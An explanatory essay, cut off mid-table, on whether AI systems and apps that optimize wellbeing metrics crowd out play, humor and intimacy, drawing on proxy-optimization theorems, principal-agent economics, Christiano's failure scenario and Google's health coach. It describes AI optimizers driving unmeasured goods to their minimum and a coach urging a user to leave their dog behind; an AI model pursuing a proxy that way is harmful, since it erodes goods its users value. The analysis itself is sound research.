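# Do AI systems that optimize wellbeing metrics crowd out play, humor and intimacy?

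## Play, humor, intimacy and the metrics that stand for a good life

Software that advises people on how to live uses wellbeing metrics to distinguish good advice from bad. These are numbers that stand for how well someone's life is going, such as hours slept, steps walked or answers to a satisfaction survey. AI systems can search for whatever advice or content improves these numbers. But the numbers measure play, humor and intimacy poorly, so these parts of life may suffer when a system optimizes something else. They may also be unaffected or even benefit, since a rested person is often better company.

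A sleep app might give its user a nightly score that drops every Thursday, when the user has dinner with friends and gets home after midnight. The app suggests leaving by ten, the user does, and the score goes up. The app had recorded the last two hours of dinner, when the jokes got sillier and somebody finally talked about their divorce, only as a late bedtime. The user isn't obviously worse off now, since the dinners may have become a chore or the user may have badly needed the sleep, but the score would be the same whether leaving early helped or hurt.

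### What the three goods are

The classic account of play comes from the Dutch historian Huizinga (1949), in *Homo Ludens*. He held that play is first of all voluntary, and that play on command is at best an imitation of it. He also described play as separate from ordinary life, limited in time and place, and satisfying in itself. *Homo Ludens: A Renewed Reading* (2022) counts six elements in his one-sentence definition, which also includes binding rules that the players freely accept and a feeling of tension and joy. Huizinga complained that biologists and psychologists accounted for play by its uses, such as burning off energy or training the young, but never explained what makes it fun. He also doubted that science had reduced this quality to quantities.

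The philosopher Bernard Suits gave a stricter definition of play in 1977, which Reimer (2024) partly defends in *Play as an Autotelic Activity*. Suits held that play is autotelic, meaning done for its own sake, and that it temporarily diverts resources that normally serve some useful purpose. In one of his examples, a boy plays with his mashed potatoes instead of eating them. Other philosophers doubt that play must involve such a diversion, and Reimer leaves the point open. When play does divert resources, it produces the same conflict as in the sleep app example, where the dinner takes hours from sleep and the app records only the lost sleep.

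Reimer argues that an activity can involve goals and still be play, as long as the activity as a whole is done for its own sake. Someone baking a cake breaks eggs to make batter and makes batter to have a cake, yet may bake the cake simply because they like baking. If they bake it to serve at a birthday party, the whole activity becomes a means to something else. Similarly, one person in a football match can be playing while another is working for money. The philosopher Stephen Schmid would rather define play by the player's reasons, such as fun or challenge. Reimer replies that a person can act from pleasure and still do the thing for its own sake. People's motives are often mixed, which makes any such line hard to draw in practice.

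Humor is making and enjoying what people find funny. In a common philosophical account, it comes from incongruity, a clash between what someone expects and what happens. Huizinga distinguished humor from play, pointing out that chess players and footballers can be completely serious and that a clown's act is comic without being genuine play. A count of games played therefore gives little information about jokes.

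Intimacy is closeness that people build through mutual disclosure, responsiveness and affection, with or without sex. In 1988, the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver described it as a process in which one person reveals something, the other responds, and the first feels understood and cared for. Time spent together measures intimacy poorly, since two people can share a sofa every night without disclosing anything.

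### Whether they are good in themselves

According to *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025), philosophers mostly recognize three kinds of theory about what makes a life go well. Hedonists say a life goes well when it contains more pleasant than unpleasant experience. Desire theorists say it goes well when the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists name several goods, such as knowledge, love and friendship, and may include pleasure among them.

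What a metric could miss depends on which theory of wellbeing is right. If hedonism is right, the dinner mattered for the pleasure it gave, and a good enough record of pleasure would miss nothing. A desire theorist would ask whether the user wanted the evening more than the sleep. On an objective list theory, losing friendship can be bad for someone even if their reported happiness stays the same. So two people could agree on every fact about the sleep app and still disagree about whether it did any harm.

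Philosophers have paid the closest attention to games. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules that forbid carrying it there. Suits thought game-playing was the highest good because it is what people would do with their time in a utopia that supplied every useful thing. In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas make more modest claims and disagree with each other. Hurka counts game-playing as one good among several and thinks its value comes largely from difficulty, since achieving something hard is worthwhile even when the goal is trivial. Tasioulas thinks the main good in a game is play, not achievement. A fitness app that sets hard targets might therefore preserve everything Hurka values in a game but lose the play that Tasioulas values.

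Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, starts instead from political justice and lists ten "central capabilities" that a decent political order must secure for every citizen up to some threshold. The ninth is play: "Being able to laugh, to play, to enjoy recreational activities." Love and attachment come under emotions, and opportunities for sexual satisfaction under bodily integrity, so the list includes play, humor and intimacy, but as freedoms. Nussbaum sees a large moral difference between a policy that promotes health and one that promotes the capability for health, because only the latter respects a person's own choice of how to live. She is writing about governments, but by analogy, a user who reads the app's advice, thinks it over and goes home early has lost nothing, while one whose insurer charges more for a low sleep score has lost some freedom, even if they still choose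 to stay out.

### What the metrics record

Wellbeing metrics come in a few main kinds. On a life-satisfaction scale, people judge their life as a whole. In momentary mood reports, people record how they feel right now, usually in response to phone prompts at scattered times of day, so the reports capture the pleasure of a good evening only if a prompt arrives during it. Profiles split wellbeing into parts. The best known is the psychologist Martin Seligman's PERMA. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* lists its five parts as positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Behavioral and bodily signals, such as steps, heart rate and hours asleep, can be collected cheaply and continuously without questions, but they are the furthest of these metrics from anything a philosopher would call a good life.

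When a system optimizes one of these numbers in place of the thing people care about, the number is a proxy. How good a proxy it can be depends partly on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it should measure. Researchers have no independent measure of how well a life is going, so they check whether the score agrees with other measures of the same thing, differs from measures of other things, and changes when events should change it.

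The standard life-satisfaction question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a post from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and other groups, makes a fair case for it. The post argues that passing moods hardly affect the answers, that the answers fit the way people make major life decisions, and that the question works similarly across countries. This is evidence that the question measures people's overall judgment of their lives, but much weaker evidence that the answer would shift if a weekly dinner ended two hours early. Play, humor and intimacy affect the answer only as part of a single judgment that also covers money, health and work. The steadiness of the answers makes the question valid for its purpose but slow to register a small loss in one part of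 life.

Some wellbeing surveys do touch on humor. The polling company Gallup, for example, asks people around the world, "Did you smile or laugh a lot yesterday?" The question doesn't capture what was funny or whether anyone shared the joke, and a polite smile at a customer counts as much as helpless laughter. The PERMA-Profiler, a questionnaire that the psychologists Julie Butler and Margaret Kern published in 2016, includes "To what extent do you feel loved?" This item measures affection received, which is part of intimacy, but not whether the respondent confides in anyone or listens well. The questionnaire has no item on play, which can show up only indirectly, in questions about joy or losing track of time, and absorbing work would raise scores on the latter just as well.

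Play, humor and intimacy are hard-to-measure goods in the sense that common metrics capture them poorly or not at all. Psychologists have built dedicated scales for all three, but general wellbeing metrics rarely include them.

### Engagement is a different target

Much of the public criticism of AI-driven products concerns engagement, meaning clicks, minutes of use and return visits. (In PERMA, "engagement" means a person's absorption in what they are doing.) The Partnership on AI post describes the usual complaint, that a social media product built to maximize engagement may learn to addict people to clickbait and outrage. That complaint doesn't necessarily apply to a system that optimizes a wellbeing metric. Time on a site is easy to log, while The Gradient notes that a felt sense of meaning or the quality of a relationship is hard to measure, especially from what a user does inside one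 app, so the two kinds of system will make different errors. A feed tuned for minutes watched could easily show too many jokes. One tuned for "worth your time" ratings could show better jokes, but it could also show too few if people feel slightly embarrassed to rate a joke highly.

In late 2017 Facebook changed its video product as part of a new emphasis on "meaningful social interactions", and told investors that the changes had cut time on Facebook by roughly 5 percent that quarter, or about 50 million hours a day. The fall suggests that the company had moved away from short-term engagement. It does not show whether users' lives got better, and Partnership on AI found no public account of the effects on wellbeing.

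### A test for crowding out

Crowding out means that optimizing one thing reduces the amount or quality of another good, compared with what would have happened otherwise. In the simplest case, people have fewer late dinners and nothing replaces them. In another, the dinners continue but get worse because one guest keeps checking the time.

Crowding out is hardest to see when it changes only a person's reason for doing something. Suppose the app adds a "social connection" target, and the user now goes to dinner to meet it. On Reimer's account, the evening has become a means, like the cake baked for a party, but an observer counting dinners would see no difference. A researcher would have to ask people why they went and whether they would still go if the target disappeared. This change matters most for play, which by definition depends on the reason for doing it. In contrast, a joke told to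 cheer someone up is still a joke, and friends who meet on a doctor's advice may still become close.

Some findings ought to count against crowding out. If the friends switch to Saturday lunch and laugh just as much, the app has changed when they meet but not how much they enjoy it. If the dinners were already becoming less frequent because people had small children, the app did not cause the decline. A before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish that decline from one the app caused, so an evaluation also needs to include people who never got the advice.

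A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of users who do not receive a change, so their outcomes show roughly what would have happened to the other users without it. Researchers often express the difference between the two groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome typically varies between people. If evenings out have an SD of about two a month, losing one a month is a fall of half an SD.

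### Where the worry comes from

The fear that optimization might remove play, humor and intimacy is older than today's apps. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes a scenario called "All-Work-And-No-Fun". He writes that much of the meaning in human life arguably depends on enjoying things like humor, love, game-playing, sex and friendship for their own sake. These tastes helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but there is no guarantee that they will keep doing so. The fittest minds of the future might do nothing but drudgery, "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

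Bostrom considers one reason for hope, that joking and dancing may remain useful as displays of fitness that take resources to perform. He is skeptical, partly because direct checks could do the same job with fewer resources, much as lenders today trust bank statements over Rolex watches. He does not predict that the scenario will happen. Competition between kinds of mind drives it, and it involves no wellbeing metric.

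Five years later, Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Value is Fragile* that a future could lose nearly all its worth if the system shaping it lacked just one part of human values. The main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay a single optimized experience forever. The essay never mentions play or humor, and refers readers to other posts on "Fun Theory". It does touch on intimacy by imagining a mind that feels it has found the perfect lover, or has helped a friend, when neither is true, and such a mind would score very well on self-reported mood.

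In the comments under the heading *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one person rated the chance that an evolved alien species would have a sense of humor as low, and the chance that it would have something like pleasure and pain as high. Another asked what humor had to do with whether a civilization was complex and interesting. If the low estimate is right, we should not expect humor to emerge by itself in a system built for other ends. The second commenter's question is harder to answer because it is about whether the absence of humor would matter.

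The version closest to present-day products is in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that improve a measurable result, so it speeds up the pursuit of easy-to-measure goals more than hard-to-measure ones. For example, he contrasts improving someone's reported life satisfaction with actually helping them live a good life. His examples include neither play nor humor, so the specific claim that wellbeing metrics crowd out these goods combines Bostrom's list with Christiano's mechanism.

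*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that this part of the argument is likely enough to be worth worrying about, and offers three objections without calling any of them decisive. The post from Partnership on AI offers the practical reply that people supervise today's systems and can change the objective when it causes harm. That is a real safeguard, provided that someone looks for harm the metric doesn't measure.

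## What an optimizer does to a good its target leaves out

Christiano points out that machine learning favors easy-to-measure goals, but that leaves open what happens to hard-to-measure ones. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which the hard-to-measure goals are met as little as possible. The result depends on a few assumptions, which fit some parts of life much better than others.

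### The model and its main theorem

The model represents the world as a list of numbers, called features, one for each thing a person cares about. For a user of the sleep app, one feature might be hours of sleep and another might be hours spent joking with friends. True utility is a single number for how good the whole list is for the person, and it increases whenever one feature increases and the others stay the same. The AI system has no access to true utility. It maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of the features, because its designers could not list or measure them all.

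The model also limits resources such as time and money. Increasing any feature uses some of them, so at some point one feature can rise only if another falls. Each feature also has a lower bound, such as zero for hours of joking.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system keeps raising the proxy until the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound. If a user still spends an hour a week joking with friends, for example, the world hasn't reached that state. Cutting the hour by ten minutes wouldn't lower the proxy, which doesn't depend on jokes, and would free ten minutes for sleep, which would raise the proxy. The same reasoning applies until no joking is left, even though the proxy doesn't penalize jokes.

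Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a feed that ranks posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can sum to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, partly because community well-being is hard to measure. As the system optimizes, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, and the same happens with any other pair of features. They describe engagement quality as "meaningful interactions", so even a proxy that includes something worthwhile can do harm because of what it omits.

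In the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer wrote that the result depends heavily on the assumptions about everything strictly increasing. This is right, since the proof works only if every bit of joking uses up something that the system could spend on sleep. Another reviewer objected that the model assumes an AI agent able to perform arbitrary tasks, while real systems have narrow ones. This objection is stronger for a sleep app, which can influence little besides bedtimes, than for a general-purpose assistant that helps plan someone's whole week.

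### Whether anyone ends up worse off

The theorem is about where the omitted features end up, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". If an hour of exercise were always worth twice as much to someone as an hour of play, the best life available to them would contain no play. To show actual harm, they prove a second theorem, which assumes, roughly, that any extreme enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of true utility, however low, full optimization will push the person down to that level or below if an omitted feature can fall far enough.

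The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this last proviso matters a great deal. In Neth's example, people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when happiness and beauty are each about 3.32. But beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy reduces beauty to zero and raises happiness to about 4.25, which leaves true utility at about 4.25 as well.

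A world that started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, has lost a lot, while one that started with 2 of each, for a total of 4, has gained slightly even though it has no beauty left. The assumption behind the second theorem holds in both cases. The poorer world still gains because beauty can't go below zero, which limits how much damage its loss can do. Neth also objects that the assumption rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although maximizing a proxy can clearly do harm on such views too.

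Play and humor seem to have a natural minimum, since nobody can play for fewer than zero hours, but intimacy may not. A couple who stop confiding in each other could become polite strangers, or they could come to despise each other, which is worse than having no relationship. So the very bad outcomes in the second theorem are more plausible for intimacy than for play.

Neth proposes two other conditions that better explain when maximizing a proxy is bad. Minimal Balance holds when every best achievable state has more than the minimum of at least one omitted feature. Full optimization takes all the omitted features to their minimum, so it can't reach a best state when this condition holds. Neth defends the condition by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good settlement wouldn't leave everyone who was absent with nothing. The happiness-and-beauty example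 satisfies Minimal Balance wherever the world starts, because the best state always includes 3.32 of beauty. But the world that started with 2 of each still ended up better than it began, so Minimal Balance alone does not imply that optimization is worse than doing nothing.

Actual Balance compares the outcome with the present instead. It holds when some omitted feature is now above its minimum and the present state is better than every achievable state in which that feature is at its minimum. If the present state has 3 of each feature, the condition holds, because the total of 6 is higher than 4.25, the most that any world without beauty can reach, but it fails if the present state has only 2 of each. When the condition holds, full optimization must eventually leave people worse off than they were.

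Whether Actual Balance holds for play depends on the person. One test is to ask someone whether they would trade their present life for the healthiest, best-rested life they could have without any play. Many people would presumably refuse, though they might be wrong about how such a life would feel. They might accept if they had to give up only a smaller good, such as chatting with strangers at a bus stop. They wouldn't need to put a number on play to answer, because, as Neth points out, Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse.

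These results all concern the long run and don't establish how quickly it arrives. Neth notes that characterizing the short run would take stronger assumptions about how the system optimizes. If a sleep app would need a century to eliminate late dinners entirely, its users have little reason to worry about that end state, though they might still care about what happens before then.

### Twenty free hours

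In a made-up example of what can happen along the way, someone has twenty free hours a week and spends x hours on exercise, which a watch records, and y hours on play, which it doesn't. The true value of the week is √x + √y, so each extra hour of either activity adds less than the hour before. The watch's score is √x. Real people's values are surely more complicated than this formula.

| Situation | Exercise (hours) | Play (hours) | True value |
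|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 16 | 6.00 |
| Best split | 10 | 10 | 6.32 |
| Highest score when only exercise counts | 20 | 0 | 4.47 |
| Highest score when play also counts, with weight 0.3 | 18.35 | 1.65 | 5.57 |
| Highest score when only exercise counts, with at least 8 hours of play | 12 | 8 | 6.29 |

The watch helps this person at first, because they were exercising too little. Moving six hours from play to exercise raises the value of their week from 6.00 to 6.32, though it also crowds out play, which falls from sixteen hours to ten. Moving more hours than that leads to proxy failure, where pushing the proxy higher makes the true outcome worse. The person is still no worse off than at the start until they exercise for more than sixteen hours. A fall in play is therefore not by itself evidence of harm, and a researcher who finds one also has to ask what the person gained in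 return.

Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best outcome and the proxy's outcome, here 6.32 − 4.47 = 1.85. Actual proxy loss is the gap between the starting point and the proxy's outcome, here 6.00 − 4.47 = 1.53. Ideal proxy loss is also the most it would be worth giving up, in the same units, to find out what matters to the person and maximize that instead.

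The effect depends on the starting point. Someone who already exercises for twelve hours and plays for eight loses value from the first hour they move from play to exercise. But someone who exercises for four hours, plays for four and wastes the other twelve has a week worth only 4.00. If the watch gets them to exercise for all twenty hours, their week is worth 4.47, so they are better off even without any play, as in Neth's world that started with 2 of each. Actual Balance holds for anyone who already uses all twenty hours and spends some of them on each activity, because every such mixture is worth more than 4.47.

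Including play in the score reduces the loss, but a small weight doesn't eliminate it. If the score is √x + 0.3√y, perhaps because play slightly improves the user's resting heart rate, it is highest with 1.65 hours of play. The week is then worth 5.57, better than 4.47 but still worse than at the start. With a weight of 0.5, four hours of play remain and the person is as well off as at the start. Keeping all sixteen hours would take a weight of 2.

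How the score combines features matters as well as the weight each one gets. If the score added up hours, as x + 0.3y, every hour moved from play to exercise would raise it by 0.7, so the highest-scoring week would have no play even though play counts. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. They show that for every state in which no feature can rise without another falling, there is a proxy that rewards every feature and still leads to that state. The week with no play is one such state in the twenty-hour example. They give the example of a restaurant run by an AI agent whose objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, but which may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues note that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely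 to produce them. Still, adding a question about play to a wellbeing index does not guarantee that play will survive.

Setting a minimum amount of play works much better in this example. If the watch can't cut play below eight hours, the person ends up with 6.29, close to the best possible. The watch doesn't need to measure how good the play is, but someone has to choose a sensible minimum. A minimum of one hour gives only 5.36, while any minimum from four to sixteen hours leaves the person at least as well off as they were before. Neth, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, discuss other remedies, such as changing the proxy over time.

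The example assumes that the watch changes how the person spends their time but not what they care about. It therefore leaves out what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simplified, often numerical version of a person's values replaces the original.

### When a person does the optimizing

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the AI system itself moves resources, whereas with a fitness tracker or a workplace dashboard, the software sets a score and a person decides how to respond. Economists have studied the second case for decades, because employers also have to reward what they can measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that AI designers, like people who write contracts, have to translate their goals into rules that leave things out.

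The standard model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which starts from a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect things like curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics could be right even if the teachers are conscientious, because pay for one task affects how people divide their attention among all their tasks.

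In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and in the main version, how much the worker minds the work depends only on the total effort. The employer sees a noisy measure of some tasks and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with the measure. The worker enjoys some amount of work and will do that much without a bonus. One example is a contractor remodeling a home. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without some of these. If the contract includes any bonus for finishing on time, an hour spent on courtesy earns less than an hour spent on speed, so the contractor spends no time on courtesy. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

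This is a reason to use weak incentives, or none at all in the extreme case where effort can move freely between tasks, because even a tiny bonus then draws all of it away from courtesy. In the twenty-hour example, the shift is more gradual because the person's first hours of play are worth much more to them than their last. How far a small reward shifts someone's behavior therefore depends on how easily they can swap one activity for another and how much they would miss the one they gave up.

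Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that aren't perfect substitutes. When only one of two tasks is measured, the numerator of their formula for the best bonus is B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of adding effort to the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task becomes more costly. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus is smaller, possibly negative. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger, because it encourages effort on both.

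Holmstrom and Milgrom cite indirect evidence. Studies had found that electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, when it was hard to measure what each salesperson sold. This fits the theory's prediction that employers will offer weaker incentives when measurement is poor, but it doesn't show anyone neglecting an unmeasured task.

The theory also gives one reason to worry less about crowding out. An employer can get people to work by rewarding the work or by restricting what else they do. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that employers will let a salesperson on commission do more personal business during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to sell. By the same logic, a company that measures results well might care less about long lunches and jokes in the corridor.

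### When crowding out should not occur

The theorem and the multitask model both depend on the omitted good competing with something the score rewards, and on a person or system pursuing the score hard. Crowding out should be small or absent in three kinds of cases where these conditions don't hold.

An optimizer may keep a good that its target leaves out if the good itself raises the score. If a weekly game of cards lowers someone's stress and they sleep better for it, a system that maximizes sleep has a reason to keep the game. But the game has to cause the better sleep. If people who play cards sleep better only because they have more free time, the system could raise the score by giving them the free time without the cards. Neth similarly argues that when a proxy merely correlates with what people care about, the correlation may disappear once a system starts to optimize. The effect also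 has to be large enough, as the weights of 0.3 and 0.5 show, and there must be no easier way to get the same points.

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) illustrates this last problem with a simulated agent that wanders a grid looking for squares that meet its needs, from shelter to belonging. In a supportive version of the grid, the squares that attract the agent most also meet its needs fastest, so Lehman expects engagement and flourishing to go together. A hostile version adds squares that look like very attractive sources of belonging but satisfy the need slowly, and there Lehman expects engagement to rise at the expense of flourishing. Lehman chose how attractive and satisfying each square would be, so the grid illustrates the idea but is not evidence about people. It also concerns engagement rather than a wellbeing metric, but a wellbeing score could have the same weakness if, say, a friendly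 notification raised someone's "connection" rating as much as a real conversation did.

Pursuing the score can instead make the good easier to enjoy, as when better sleep makes someone better company. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, this is the case where C₁₂ is negative.

An optimizer also shouldn't crowd out a good that doesn't compete with its target for time or other resources. A joke takes a few seconds, and a game of football with friends can be both play and exercise. If all twenty free hours went to football and counted fully as both, the week would be worth √20 + √20, or about 8.94. Twenty hours alone on a treadmill would get the same score from the watch, but the week would be worth only about 4.47. So whether the user still plays depends on other things, such as which activity the app suggests first. Of the three goods, humor probably competes least for time, while intimacy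 often takes long stretches of it.

Finally, the optimization may be weak. A user who follows the watch's advice only halfway, exercising for twelve hours instead of twenty, has a week worth 6.29. People ignore a lot of advice, and many apps have little control over what their users do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result about AI systems, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". In their model, a very capable system that maximizes an imperfect proxy does worse than a default that involves no information about people's goals. But when the system also has to stay close to the default, some proxy and some amount of optimization will do better than the default, however little information about people's goals the proxy contains. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version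 during later training. The theorem doesn't specify how much optimization is right in any real case, so designers of a wellbeing app would have to find that out by watching what happens to its users.

### What each case predicts

If play competes with the score and the optimization is strong, users should play less than a holdout group, and the difference should be greater when the reward for a high score is larger. The activities that take the most time without raising the score should decline first. People's own judgments of their lives might improve for a while before getting worse. The losses should appear earliest among those who already did a lot of the measured activity, like the person who started with twelve hours of exercise.

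If play raises the score, play should hold steady or increase as the score goes up, and preventing people from playing should lower their scores. People should also shift toward the kinds of play that raise the score most. Someone might play more football and give up card games, so a count of total hours could miss the change. If a better score instead makes play easier, users should play more than the holdout group or enjoy it more, even when play has no effect on the score.

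If play doesn't compete with exercise for time, the extra hours of exercise should come from elsewhere, such as time people used to waste, or overlap with play. A time diary would show this. Play should then stay about the same even under strong optimization.

Play could remain almost unchanged because it doesn't compete with the target or because the optimization is weak. A single comparison with a holdout group could not distinguish between these explanations, but increasing the reward could. If a company doubled the points for exercise and users then gave up their card games, the games had survived only because the earlier optimization was weak.

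## Health trackers and AI coaches: how scoring an activity changes the enjoyment of it

The person in the twenty-hour example gave up hours of play for exercise but liked both activities as much as before. Real trackers may also change how much people enjoy the activities being tracked, which could damage play even when nobody spends less time on it. Most of the evidence comes from simple tracking, where a device shows a number and the wearer decides what to do. AI coaches also interpret the numbers and give advice, and researchers have run few trials of them in daily life.

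### From a wrist sensor to a piece of advice

Google tested a prototype of its AI coach, called Fitbit Insights explorer, with volunteers between October 2024 and February 2025, and released a preview of a fuller version in October 2025. On May 19, 2026, it began rolling out the finished Google Health Coach worldwide as part of a $9.99-a-month subscription. Google describes the coach as a tool for building healthy habits in fitness, nutrition, sleep and mindfulness.

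*A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) lists the main sensor readings the prototype uses: bedtime, waking time, time in each stage of sleep, steps, minutes of vigorous activity, resting heart rate and the variation in time between heartbeats. The software then compares weekends with weekdays, finds personal bests and flags readings outside the wearer's usual range. A later version added an estimate of how hard exercise had worked the heart, along with progress toward goals such as a set bedtime or a number of exercise days a week.

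Users of the current coach describe their goals, routine, equipment and injuries in an opening conversation, and the coach helps them set weekly targets. Each day it suggests what to focus on, based on their progress, the weather and their "readiness", an estimate of how well prepared the body is for exercise.

*How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) uses the question "Do I get better sleep after exercising?" to explain how the system produces a message. The software checks that it has recent data, chooses which measurements to use and compares the relevant days. It then compares the result with the user's own baseline and with population figures, considers earlier conversations and writes an answer. The user follows the advice, ignores it or argues with it, and the sensors record what happens next.

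What users tell the coach can affect later advice. The expanded system that Winslow and colleagues describe condenses users' remarks into short memories, so that "Wow, bananas are awesome!" becomes "Likes bananas", and retrieves a memory when it seems relevant. "Likes to go cycling on Sundays" helps the system suggest a Sunday workout. "Watches TV late at night" helps it answer a question about sleeping better, because late television may contribute to poor sleep. A good doctor might make the same connection. But the memory doesn't record whether the user watches alone out of boredom or with a partner at the end of a long day, unless the user has said so.

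Some users have complained about how the coach handles this kind of context. In TechRadar's *Fitbit’s Gemini AI coach is giving users ‘unhinged’ fitness advice* (2026), one Reddit user says they told the coach that their walks were slow because their dog stops to sniff things. The coach replied that it understood, but later asked whether they could leave the dog behind to speed up. Another user reported similar advice about a toddler. These look like small cases of the problem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since the device measures the user's pace but not their enjoyment of the dog's company.

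These accounts are also only anecdotes, and people are more likely to post about absurd advice than about good advice. A third user complained that the coach kept telling them to take the day off, so it doesn't always push for more exercise. The user with the toddler turned the coach off, and TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach* describes a later change that lets users hide it altogether. A coach this easy to hide is a weak optimizer, at least for users who notice that its advice is bad.

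### What the raters look for

Engineers who test changes to a coach against ratings will tend to keep the changes that raise the ratings. The questions raters answer therefore become a second target alongside the user's own. Winslow and colleagues organized their questions around safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization, and Google still uses this framework, known as SHARP. According to Patel and Thng, Google had collected more than a million human annotations with it by October 2025.

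Eighteen general raters and 15 clinical raters judged the prototype's individual responses. The clinical raters judged how much harm acting on a response could cause, how likely that harm was and whether the response agreed with medical consensus. The general raters judged, among other things, whether a response was helpful, used personal data correctly and had a suitable tone. One question was whether the coach had made a recommendation "that could improve the user's health and wellness or knowledge". No question concerned enjoyment or the user's social life.

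A thoughtful rater could still mark the advice about the dog as unhelpful, or even harmful, because these words are broad. But Winslow and colleagues based the harm ratings on standard frameworks for health risk and patient safety, under which a lonelier walk probably wouldn't count as harm.

Sex doesn't appear in the raters' questions either, though the safety tests include sexually explicit material among the topics of 19,490 queries designed to provoke unsafe output. The current coach also tracks menstrual cycles, and Google's description connects the cycle's phase to sleep, readiness and adjusting workouts "for better recovery". That may be very useful to someone planning a week of training, but it treats this part of life as an input to recovery. The evaluation of a related health agent in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) had a similar scope,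 with clinicians grading answers on context, personalization, justifiability, relevance and harm.

Enjoyment does come up in Google's research on coaching. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe an experimental system they built, which they say is not a Google product. They interviewed 11 health experts and drew up a list of coaching skills, such as finding out why a goal matters to someone and learning about their constraints and preferences. Professional coaches then rated conversations, using sample answers as a guide. The sample of an excellent answer on gathering information ends by asking the user which activities they enjoy most. Another top-scoring sample acknowledges that someone wants to build running endurance because they enjoy running.

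In one published conversation, a user who has recently left the hospital wants a lower body mass index and 10,000 steps a day. The user also wants to keep up with their husband and enjoy life, which the agent calls "a great motivator". Enjoyment and marriage are reasons to pursue the goals here, but the goals themselves are numbers. Human coaches do this too, and it is fine if the user can walk with their husband again. The coaching skills also include bringing users back to their main goal when they drift off topic, so someone who starts a funny story about their running club might soon be led back to discussing their running.

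None of this shows what happens to people who follow the advice. To evaluate the whole system, Heydari and colleagues had a language model play 50 users, and 20 human raters read the resulting transcripts. The raters chose the experimental agent's conversation as the best about 49 percent of the time, roughly twice as often as either of two alternatives. Because the users were simulated, the study couldn't detect any change in enjoyment. Winslow and colleagues collected feedback from real users, who liked seeing trends in their data and disliked obvious or generic answers. They also recommend checking whether users value the responses that raters consider helpful. That check would be a good place to add questions about enjoyment.

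### Counting shapes, steps and pages

The best-known evidence that tracking can spoil an activity comes from *The hidden cost of personal quantification* (Etkin, 2016). Etkin ran six experiments in which people colored, walked or read. In each one, only some participants could see a count of what they had done. The table is based on *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, an account from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, where Etkin is a professor.

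| Participants | Activity | Tracking | Outcome with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 students | Coloring simple shapes for 10 minutes | Running count of finished shapes | More shapes, less enjoyment, less creative coloring |
| 95 students | Walking during one day | Pedometer that participants checked regularly, against one with its display taped shut | More walking, less enjoyment |
| 100 people | Walking during one day | Visible pedometer, which some participants checked only if they wanted to | More walking, less enjoyment, less happiness and satisfaction at the end of the day |
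| 310 people | Reading for 8 minutes | Running count of pages | Less enjoyment, except among people who had first read that reading was useful |
| 236 people | Reading for 8 minutes, then 2 more without tracking | Running count of pages in the first 8 minutes | Less reading in the last 2 minutes |
| 66 people | Reading for 8 minutes | Optional page count | More pages, but less willingness to continue |

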